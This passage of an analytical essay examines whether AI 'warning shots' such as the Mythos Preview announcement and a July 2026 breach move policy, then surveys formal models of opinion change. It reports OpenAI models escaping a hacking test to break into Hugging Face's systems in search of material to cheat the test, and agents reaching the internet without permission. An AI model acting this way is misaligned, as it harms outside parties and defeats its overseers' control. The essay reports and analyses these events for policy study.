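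He also gave a 60% to 90% probability that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. With eight years left, it is too early to score the forecast. The June 2026 order wouldn't satisfy it, because the order is voluntary and concerns models' ability to hack rather than deception.

State laws are better evidence for Barnett, up to a point. California and New York now require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents. But Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that these duties apply only where an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal obligation to disclose the hack the senators were asking about. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed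 would have covered the hack, but the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Barnett had worried more about hasty, overly costly rules, but here legislators had apparently written a strict rule, and companies with a lot at stake got it narrowed.

Barnett's predictions about attention to AI risks have therefore held up well so far, but his predictions about rules have not. He also assumed that capabilities would rise noticeably over several years, giving people time to study each new risk. That assumption holds for models that companies release, but much less for models they don't release.

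### What would make a warning shot work

If attention alone doesn't produce rules, a shock might. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act against a larger danger. In 2026 a group of researchers published a framework on the forum LessWrong for predicting which warning shots would succeed. It has eight criteria:

- The event is likely enough to happen at all.
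- It is timely, coming while prevention is still possible.
- It is visceral, so that people feel it.
- It is sudden, so that people experience it as a single moment and don't get used to it by degrees.
- It is unexpected, and makes people revise what they believed.
- People attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right to.
- It causes a backlash against further AI development.
- A response is available, meaning that somebody well placed is already advocating a workable policy.

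The researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's understanding would kill everyone, and they already wanted an immediate halt to frontier development. Their views matter most for the backlash criterion. Suppose a disaster led governments to impose strict security rules and spend heavily on defence, while AI companies carried on building. Someone who thinks AI is manageable would call that a success, but it is a failure under the framework. The other criteria would be useful to people with different views.

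The researchers graded several kinds of event on every criterion except the availability of a response, which depends little on the event. A pandemic that someone created with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. But it would be hard to attribute to AI, because a pathogen needn't carry any trace of AI assistance. Scientists still argue over where the 1918 influenza began. The company whose model the culprit used might have kept no record of the conversation, or might choose not to disclose it. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to regulate AI, and doctors would be using AI to fight the disease, which would make a backlash against AI less likely.

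Military uses of AI are less likely to serve as a warning. The US armed forces have for years used Maven, a system that analyses data to help find targets, and it now has an estimated 80,000 users. It spread gradually and much of what it does is secret, so the public had no single event to react to. Footage of armed robots controlling a crowd would shock people, but they might blame the police or the manufacturer and ignore the companies that develop the AI. Robots can also save soldiers' lives in war. Ukraine's military credits them with cutting casualties by up to 30%, and people who hear this will probably want more robots. Much better drone software might alarm defence officials, but the military would probably invest in it.

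A cyberattack on critical infrastructure is likely, and it can have a visceral effect on people if it disrupts daily life. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, and drivers queued for petrol although the pipeline was undamaged. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians was technically harder, but power returned within hours and few people outside the security profession remember it. Such attacks no longer surprise people much, which makes them weaker warnings. The researchers also expect companies to respond to an AI-assisted attack by selling AI-assisted defence.

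They conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. The gradings are coarse and are based on a few historical comparisons, so they don't justify much confidence either way. They can now be compared with two real events.

### Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. There had been no accident and no victim, so the announcement tested whether a capability alone can alarm people.

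The model did alarm the elite. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners, and that the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. It also reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

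The proposal then shrank. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made vetting mandatory. A later draft made it voluntary and gave the government 90 days with a model. The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but cancelled it at the last minute, after technology executives and the president's advisers objected. The order Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days. It also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate the search for software flaws.

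CSIS judged that concern about Mythos had barely changed the administration's general approach. Most of the major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. Even this modest change may not be entirely due to Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that a related plan, for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that governments use, was in the works before Mythos appeared, according to one person with knowledge of the plan.

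The government reached a decision in about two months in this case, compared with 24 months in the hypothetical timetable. Between spring and summer, officials noticed the model, formed a view, made it a priority and signed a document. Elite opinion can therefore move very quickly without an accident, although the document required nothing of the companies.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

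The other event did harm a real company. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented". Chris Painter of METR told the Senate that about 700 AI agents took part, although the immediate damage was limited.

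OpenAI changed its behaviour most. For two weeks it stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune (2026) reported that new safeguards would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. The company also decided to rewrite its safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) and delayed its next model, Astra, by some weeks.

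It is hard to say how much of this was due to the incident, because OpenAI had also found that Astra, which was not involved in the hack, might be dangerously good at hacking. In August OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, according to a separate report by Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". Both statements could be true. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier company had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk. That February, Anthropic had weakened its earlier promise to pause in such circumstances.

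Politicians also reacted quickly. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members from both parties introduced a bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). It would make the largest AI companies build a way to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The White House said it was monitoring the situation (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI, and two of them, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, attributed this to "AI panic".

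Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general elsewhere asked it to preserve documents. A legal advocacy group sued to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and OpenAI calls the case meritless. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. But by the end of September, politicians had done nothing that limited what companies could train or test.

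One of the more serious efforts in Congress, a safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating, apparently had a different origin. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people familiar with the talks who said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. If they are right, one public resignation moved those senators more than the hacking of a company by 700 agents did. That fits Yudkowsky's account of the smoke-filled room rather well, since a researcher who resigns publicly makes it easier for others to be seen reacting.

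The same could be said of what happened inside OpenAI before the breach. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These employees may have been used to such incidents, and nobody has shown that they were afraid of looking foolish. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the hack felt like a big warning shot from the outside, but that related incidents had been happening internally for a while.

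### Scoring the two events

How well each event meets the eight criteria is a matter of judgment, but a rough scoring looks like this.

| Criterion | Mythos Preview | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | It happened | It happened |
| Timely | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral | Weak: no victim and little to see | Moderate: a real victim, limited harm |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes for the public, less so for OpenAI staff |
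| Unexpected | Yes for many bankers and officials | Partly: specialists had long predicted something similar |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | Yes, once OpenAI disclosed it |
| Backlash | Mixed: talk of licensing, but a rush to get access | Mixed: pauses, bills and a lawsuit, but also calls for more defensive AI |
| Response available | Voluntary testing | Draft bills, but no existing rule that applied |

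Calling the two events "probably" timely means only that they happened while humans still controlled AI. Whether there is still time to pass and enforce a law depends on how long takeoff lasts.

The Hugging Face incident had an emotional effect on at least one person, even though few people can picture a software flaw. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who had read about AI risk for years and found some of the arguments intellectually convincing, but had remained sceptical deep down until the hack. This is only one person, who already followed the subject closely, but the post suggests that a warning shot may work mainly by turning existing beliefs into motivation. If so, it would do less for people who have never heard the arguments.

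Everyone agreed that an AI had carried out the hack, but it was less clear what the hack showed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, denied that the agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Hobbhahn saw the same event as a wake-up call about losing control of AI. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about what kind of danger it was, which is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by arguable smoke. Despite this disagreement, both parties in Congress drafted bills.

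The comparison suggests that officials and company leaders don't need an accident before they react. A capability was enough to prompt a presidential order in about two months, and OpenAI's caution over Astra was also partly a response to a capability. Legislators may still be more likely to act after an accident. The two events provide very little evidence about how the public reacts. CSIS found in June, before the hack, that Americans already overwhelmingly wanted federal regulation, even if it hindered innovation somewhat. This suggests that the June order stayed voluntary for reasons other than a lack of concern among voters.

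### When alarm speeds development up

Both events did badly on backlash, because people can also use an alarming event to argue for building more AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how this could happen. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better system to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

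Something similar but milder happened after the Hugging Face incident. In its statement about the hack, OpenAI argued that security teams need advanced models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, agreed and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. After the Mythos announcement, government agencies and companies rushed to obtain the model, and OpenAI soon offered a similar one to a select group. The June order steered federal grants towards companies that build AI for detecting software flaws.

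The argument for defence has merit, even if it also helps sell models. The flaws exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and other developers will eventually have models that can find them. If defenders get early access and can repair their systems before such models spread, everyone is safer. Hugging Face also used its own AI agents to help stop the attack. But a government could fund extensive defensive work with existing models and still limit the training of stronger ones. Alarm speeds up development when people treat defence and training stronger models as the same thing, because each new threat then becomes a reason to fund the next model, which creates new threats.

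Alarm can also feed a race, because the more dangerous a technology looks, the worse it seems to let a rival have it first. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, and the United States responded by trying to build one before Germany could. At the Senate hearing in September, Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, argued for better safeguards but against stopping: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, was more sceptical and asked why a government that strictly controls the internet would let AI agents run loose in its own economy. His question only partly answers Ernst, because China could keep AI agents under tight control at home and still train more powerful models.

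It is hard to measure whether the two events sped up or slowed down AI development overall. The slowdown is easier to see, and it was small. In the earlier example, where capability doubles every six months, it grows about 5% in two weeks, and OpenAI paused only part of its training. Any speedup would show up later, in grants, customers and investors' expectations.

The policy that follows a shock depends partly on who has a plan ready. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the Iraqi government, even though it had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had wanted to overthrow it for years, and the attacks gave them an opening. The supplement concludes that people who want a halt should prepare now. Some already have. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher,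 Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that would stop dangerous advances and keep current AI available. But a draft treaty is only useful if officials want to use it. When the White House sought a response to Mythos in the spring of 2026, it expanded the voluntary testing already running at the Commerce Department.

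## What do models of opinion predict when the facts change quickly?

Officials will use a draft treaty only once enough of them want it, and their views may shift gradually or suddenly. Sociologists, economists and mathematicians have built formal models of both kinds of change. Most of this work predates modern AI, and its examples are riots, revolutions and farmers watching their neighbours. It is still useful because it shows how the speed at which facts change can alone distort what people believe, even if nobody becomes lazier or more stubborn.

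### Gradual updating

Suppose people correct their beliefs bit by bit. Call AI capability C and what people believe it to be O, and assume that belief moves towards the truth at a rate proportional to the error:

dO/dt = k(C − O)

The constant k is the speed of correction. If k is 1 per year, and capability jumps once and then stops changing, people close half of the gap in about eight months and 90% of it in a little over two years.

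But AI capability keeps growing. If capability C grows as e^(gt), belief O eventually grows at the same rate but stays at a fixed fraction f of C. Substituting O = fC into the equation gives gf = k(1 − f), so f = k/(k + g). Beliefs then lag capability by ln(1 + g/k)/g, the time capability takes to grow from the level people believe in to the actual one.

The table shows the results for a public with k = 1 and for AI company insiders with k = 12, who correct themselves twelve times as fast. The figures are only illustrative because nobody has measured either speed.

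| Capability doubles every | Public belief as a share of the truth | Public delay | Insiders' belief as a share of the truth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 months | 59% | 9.1 months | 95% |
| 6 months | 42% | 7.5 months | 90% |
| 3 months | 27% | 5.7 months | 81% |

When capability doubles every three months instead of every six, the public's beliefs are less out of date but underestimate capability by more. At the slower pace, real capability is 2.4 times what people believe. That is a gap of 1.25 doublings, or about 7.5 months. At the faster pace, it is 3.8 times what people believe, a gap of 1.9 doublings, or about 5.7 months. A government could therefore truthfully report that public knowledge was less out of date than before, even though it had become less accurate. For someone deciding whether a system is safe to release, the size of the underestimate matters more than the delay.

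The finding that the delay shrinks also depends on how people correct their beliefs. If they think in doublings and correct a fixed share of the doublings they have missed, the delay is 12 months at any pace. Belief is then 25% of the truth with six-month doublings and 6% with three-month ones, so the shortfall grows as AI speeds up in both versions. It would stay the same only if people also corrected themselves faster. In the first version, for example, doubling both g and k leaves belief at 42% of the truth. People could correct themselves faster if AI rose up the public agenda. They could also do better by extrapolating the trend, though they tend to misjudge exponential growth.

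The equation also predicts that insiders' and the public's estimates of AI capability will diverge as progress speeds up. With six-month doublings, the insiders' estimate is 2.1 times the public's, and with three-month doublings it is 3.1 times, although neither group has changed its habits. The survey by Sacher and colleagues provides some evidence against this. A simple lag would make the two groups differ about what AI can do today, but they differed mainly about 2030. The questions may have been too coarse to detect a difference about today, since two people can agree that AI writes code and disagree about how well. But it seems more likely that insiders differ from the public mainly in how they extrapolate, which the equation leaves out.

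Governments act on the danger they perceive, so underestimating it could delay them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to analyze when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. It notes that countries decide based on the perceived cost of losing control of AI, and argues from expert letters, government actions and polls that this perceived cost has been rising. Suppose governments would sign a moratorium once perceived danger reached some level, and real danger grows in proportion to capability. If perception is at 42% of the true level, the real danger when they sign is 2.4 times the level at which they meant to act. At the faster pace, it is 3.8 times that level. Perceived danger can therefore rise steadily while falling further behind the real danger.

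### People who listen to each other

The equation treats everyone as if they looked at AI directly, but most people learn about it from others. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot studied in 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's.

Suppose the public puts the chance of some AI disaster at 20% and legislators put it at 60%. In each round, each group updates its estimate, giving 95% weight to its own and 5% to the other's. After one round the public is at 22% and legislators are at 58%. The gap shrinks by a tenth each round, so it halves in about 6.6 rounds (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9), and both groups eventually reach 40%. If legislators give the public's estimate only 1% weight, halving takes about 11 rounds and both groups end up at 53%, much closer to where the legislators began.

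This kind of agreement does not show that the estimate is accurate. The model adds no new facts after the start, so the two groups would converge on 40% whether the real chance were 5% or 90%.

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, compared this rule with others that allow lasting disagreement. In one example, a person gives less weight each round to somebody whose view never changes. If the weight falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the two eventually agree. If it falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original disagreement remains forever. In Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's version, people stay partly attached to their starting opinions. For example, four people who start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Plain averaging with the same weights would bring all four to 75, the view of the one person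 who listens to nobody.

Hegselmann and Krause mainly explore "bounded confidence", in which people average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own. They simulated 625 people whose opinions started at random points between 0 and 1. When people listened to anyone within 0.25 of their own opinion, they all came to agree. With a distance of 0.15 they formed two camps, and with 0.01 they ended up with 38 separate opinions. Camps form because people at the extremes hear only from one side, so they move inwards and bunch together. The bunches then pull people out of the middle. Once the gap between two neighbouring opinions is wider than the distance within which people listen, it never closes.

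When a model includes experts who follow the evidence, the public can keep up with them only if their views change slowly enough. Suppose experts and the public start at the same point on an opinion scale from 0 to 1. The public closes 10% of the gap each round, and stops listening to experts who are more than 0.15 away. If new evidence moves the experts by 0.01 a round, the gap levels off at 0.10 and the public keeps following. If it moves them by 0.02, the gap grows toward 0.20 and passes 0.15 in round 14. From then on the public ignores the experts, even if they have been right throughout.

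This example is invented, and real people might change their minds because of a product they use or an accident, even when experts can't persuade them. But it shows how fast progress could both widen the gap between experts and the public and keep experts from helping the public catch up. If that is right, experts might persuade more people by explaining the next step than by describing where they expect AI to be in five years.

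### Cascades

Averaging models mostly produce smooth change, but opinion sometimes moves abruptly, especially when people take cues from what others do, as the students in the smoky room did. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

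If somebody whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as decent citizens watching a troublemaker.

If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) is the share already taking part at time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people out of 100 joined in when the standard deviation was just below 12.2, but nearly everyone did when it was just above. A pollster who measured only the average threshold could not distinguish these crowds.

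Chance also affects whether a group acts. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly over a large population, and 100 people from it gather at random. There is a 37% chance that nobody in the group has threshold 0, so nothing happens. There is another 14% chance that exactly one person has threshold 0 and nobody has threshold 1, so one person acts alone. By this reckoning, one 100-member legislature might pass an AI law while another, from an equally worried country, never debates it. Real legislators aren't chosen at random and can negotiate in private, so they can overcome some of these gaps in thresholds.

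Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, showed that some of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. They let each person act with probability 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already acting and a smaller m means more randomness. Someone close to their threshold might therefore act early or hesitate. A little randomness let cascades continue past gaps between people's thresholds, which removed most of the unpredictability. It could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first. These effects were much stronger in larger groups, which suggests that the public as a whole is less likely than a committee or a handful of company leaders to stall because one person is missing.

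### Hidden preferences

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, traced people's thresholds for switching sides to "preference falsification", the practice of misstating what one wants. A person gains reputation by publicly siding with a popular party, but loses some integrity by saying what they don't believe. They switch sides when the gain in reputation outweighs the loss of integrity.

A simplified version makes the thresholds easy to calculate. Let x be how far someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of people they expect to support it publicly. Backing the opposition is worth S + x to them, and backing the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). They switch to the opposition when S exceeds their threshold, 1 − x. If x is 0.8 for everyone, they all strongly prefer the opposition, but nobody publicly supports it while they all expect less than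 20% of others to. If a minor event raises that expectation to 21%, the government loses all its public support.

Kuran used this to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone but look inevitable afterwards. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. People had hidden their opposition, and once they revealed it, historians could find plenty of causes. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that East Europeans had likewise misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

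Ordinary citizens have little reason to lie about AI in an anonymous survey, but members of the elite have more to lose by saying what they think. An employee with shares in an AI company may keep quiet about its risks, and so may a senator whose donors include AI executives. The sources who told Axios that their companies' models were too dangerous to release did so anonymously. A researcher at a safety-minded laboratory might instead hide a belief that the danger is exaggerated. Elite opinion may therefore be more likely than public opinion to change suddenly, in either direction, though nobody seems to have measured how much of it is hidden.

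Psychologists have studied a related problem called pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a view but think that others accept it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a paper about groups of AI agents, reviews the research on people. In one study, US college students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with heavy drinking, which helped keep the drinking going. In other experiments, including some on gender norms, telling people what others really thought was enough to change their behaviour quickly. If many officials privately want stronger AI rules but each believes the others don't, an anonymous poll of officials could influence them more than another expert report. The poll wouldn't help if they really do disagree about the rules.

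### Is a quarter enough?

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) directly measured a critical mass, the number of people who have to adopt a change before the rest follow. The researchers recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software sorted the members of a group into new pairs and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Both partners typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then sent in confederates who kept using a different name whatever anyone else did.

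In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the total, and all five kept the old name. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants in these groups were using the new one. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of participants in each group adopted the new name. In one matched pair, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

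Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect the 25% tipping point to be universal, though popular accounts sometimes treat it as a law of social change. In their theory, people choose whichever name has worked best in their recent encounters, so the tipping point rises with how far back they remember. Participants behaved as if they remembered about the last 12 rounds. Earlier estimates for other settings ranged from 10% to 40%.

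*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) models AI agents that copy each other, together with some stubborn agents that never change their view. The ordinary agents settle where m = tanh[β(m_tot + h)]. Here m is the balance of opinion among the ordinary agents, from −1 to 1, m_tot is the balance including the stubborn ones, β is how strongly the ordinary agents conform, and h is any built-in leaning. Stronger conformity means that a larger stubborn minority is needed to tip the group. With no built-in leaning, the minority must be about 16% of the group if β is 2, and about 24% if β is 3.

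The naming experiment also differs from the case of AI in ways that matter more than the exact percentage. Participants had no attachment to a name and lost money whenever they disagreed with a partner. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous loses no money when a neighbour disagrees, and may have strong reasons for that belief. The confederates never wavered, and they were paired with the other participants at random. A poll in which 25% of people support a pause in AI development is not evidence of a critical mass, because most of those people may rarely mention it.

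The experiment is a better guide to conventions than to beliefs. Such conventions include whether a senator can talk about an AI takeover without being ridiculed, and which tests companies regard as normal before a release. Both are mainly conventions among elites, who deal with each other often and do face consequences for not conforming.

Public opinion may reach a tipping point too late. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) reports 10,000 simulations of a society in which a committed minority starts at 10% and has to reach about 31% to change everyone's mind. In one of them, opinion tipped around 2090, after the planet had already warmed substantially. With AI, even a few months' delay could be too long if a company publishes a model's weights in the meantime.

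### Learning about a moving target

In the naming game and the riot, there is no fact to be right or wrong about. Economists have studied groups whose members try to learn a fact from one another, and a few have asked what happens when that fact keeps changing.

*Social learning in a changing world* (Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith, 1998) starts from a well-known result about imitation. People take turns choosing between two actions. Each has a private clue about which is better and can see what everyone before them chose. After a few people make the same choice, that record outweighs any one person's clue, so everyone copies it and their choices reveal no new clues. If the better action never changes, people can keep choosing the worse one forever.

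If the truth can flip with probability ε after each choice, old choices gradually lose their value as evidence, until someone's private clue counts again and the herd breaks up. If clues are right with probability α, herding on one action can happen only when ε is less than α(1 − α). For clues that are right 70% of the time, that limit is 21%, and a herd can last about 27 steps if the chance of change is 1% per step, or about five steps if it is 5%. No herds form at all if the chance of change is between 25% and 75%.

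For AI, this suggests that rapid change could free people from an outdated consensus. Someone who knows the field changes every few months has less reason to trust what respected people concluded last year and more reason to try the latest model. But the changes in this theory are random, while AI capability has mostly moved in one direction. An old demonstration of what AI could do is therefore still good evidence that it can do at least that much, but evidence of a failure goes out of date much faster. This weakens the case of people who dismiss AI because of an error they saw in 2024.

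*Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2018) models how people learn about a truth that drifts. Each person combines their neighbours' past estimates with a new, noisy signal of their own. If the group has worked out last month's truth exactly, the best weight for the new signal is q/(q + s), where q is the variance of a month's drift and s is the variance of the signal's error. When the two variances are equal, the new signal should get half the weight. If the typical monthly change then doubles, q quadruples and the new signal should get 80%.

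Often, though, the group can't work out what was true last month, because many people's estimates share the same mistake. Dasaratha and colleagues illustrate this with news outlets that all rely on one source. Suppose the truth is 10, the source reports 20, and each outlet gives equal weight to the source and its own reporting. With enough outlets, their independent errors cancel out, but the average is still 15, and adding more outlets of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

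A reader can work out the truth from a mix of outlets that give different weights to their own reporting, if the reader knows those weights. For example, half the outlets might give 80% weight to their own reporting and 20% to a shared source, while the rest give 40% and 60%. If the first group averages 12 and the second averages 16, the reader can solve 0.8θ + 0.2s = 12 and 0.4θ + 0.6s = 16 to find that the truth θ is 10 and the source's figure s is 20. Diversity can matter more than quality, so giving everyone better information may do harm if everyone gets the same kind.

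News about frontier AI looks rather like the bad case, because dozens of articles about the speed-up at Anthropic rest on a single METR assessment, and METR depended on Anthropic for access. METR may well be right, but the extra articles add no evidence. Readers also can't correct for the overlap, because they don't know how much each outlet relied on the common source. Dasaratha and colleagues found that people who ignore such overlaps always learn less than they could. Several evaluators using different methods would therefore be more useful than a single evaluator with a larger budget, even if each was somewhat less accurate.

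### Chatbots and controversies

Researchers have recently begun to add AI to these models. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a chatbot-like system to DeGroot's averaging. The system trains on a weighted average m of people's beliefs. At each step its output a becomes ρa + (1 − ρ)m, so it updates faster when ρ is lower. People then mix this output into their own opinions.

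Acemoglu and colleagues modeled an AI system that trains on people's beliefs and also influences them. If the system updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data improve what people learn in a wide variety of social networks. No range of weights does so reliably when the system updates too quickly, because it retrains on beliefs it has just influenced, counting the same evidence repeatedly and amplifying the errors of the largest group. They also found that separate systems for separate topics or communities do better than a single global one, which always makes learning worse on at least one topic.

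These models, however, assume that the truth is fixed and that nobody receives new evidence after the start, so updating slowly does no harm. When the question is what AI can do this month, a system that updates slowly gives outdated answers, while one that updates quickly risks repeating opinions it helped shape. The paper doesn't establish what speed best balances these risks.

Chatbots may already affect opinion about AI risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that AI systems consistently give a figure of about 10%, although people disagree considerably. It warns that the systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist. The study used only one English prompt, and more expensive models gave higher figures, so the answer isn't fixed. But if it were, and everyone gave it 5% weight in each round of averaging, everyone would drift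 towards 10%, and the typical distance from it would halve in about 13.5 rounds. Surveys would show growing agreement even though nobody had learned anything about the risk.

Another model, in *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026), links people's trust in government uses of AI to the intensity of public controversy about them. Trust spreads between people and responds to controversies, and each controversy makes further controversies more likely. Without the effect of trust, excess controversy is multiplied each period by γ + β, where γ is how much people remember and β is how much one controversy sets off another. If γ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the excess shrinks by a tenth each period, but if β is 0.5 instead, it grows by a tenth.

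Whether a scandal fades therefore depends on how the media and public memory work, not on how large the scandal was or how much people trusted the system beforehand, so high trust can collapse and low trust can be stable. If this is right, a modest warning shot that came when each story was prompting the next could matter more than a dramatic one. But Lai and colleagues have not estimated any of these quantities from data. They also treat γ and β as constants, whereas a very shocking event might change how long people remember.

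### What surveys could test

Repeated surveys could check several of these predictions. If people update gradually, their estimates of what AI can do now should fall further below the truth when progress speeds up. Testing this requires repeatedly asking detailed questions about AI's present abilities, which pollsters ask about less often than fear or hope. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) shows how Germans' views on AI's risks, on technology and on regulation are related. This helps identify which beliefs might change together, but the data come from a single survey in 2023, so they can't show how quickly beliefs change.

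*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured how opinion changed over a single event at Harvard with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject moved less, as expected if they had heard the arguments before. The audience had chosen to come and started out far more worried than most people. The result also doesn't show that the change lasted. But the estimates rose even though AI did not improve during the event, so some of the public's slowness may come from hearing little about AI, and much less from resistance to changing their minds.

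Bounded confidence models predict that opinions will form separate clusters and that people will pay less attention to experts whose views are far from their own. A survey experiment could vary how extreme an expert's forecast was and see when people stopped responding to it. Pollsters could look for hidden preferences by asking officials what they want and what they think their colleagues want, or by comparing anonymous answers with public statements. A large difference would mean sudden change was possible.

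A survey of thresholds would not show when the change would come. A typical survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is too large to detect a difference of one person in a hundred, and the outcome in Granovetter's square depended on a difference that small. Even a perfect survey would leave out the event that sets off the cascade.

The gradual models can't predict a date either, because a round of averaging could last a day or a year. Researchers could estimate k from past surveys, but k will probably rise when AI dominates the news and fall when something else does. Laws can also change opinion. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites research showing that legalising same-sex marriage, which US states did at different times, shifted attitudes. Forecasting when the public will be ready for an AI law might therefore require predicting when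 Congress will pass one.

People with the best information and the most at stake do not reliably see a sudden change coming. According to Kuran, Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the protests. That December, a month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

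## How has public opinion about AI moved?

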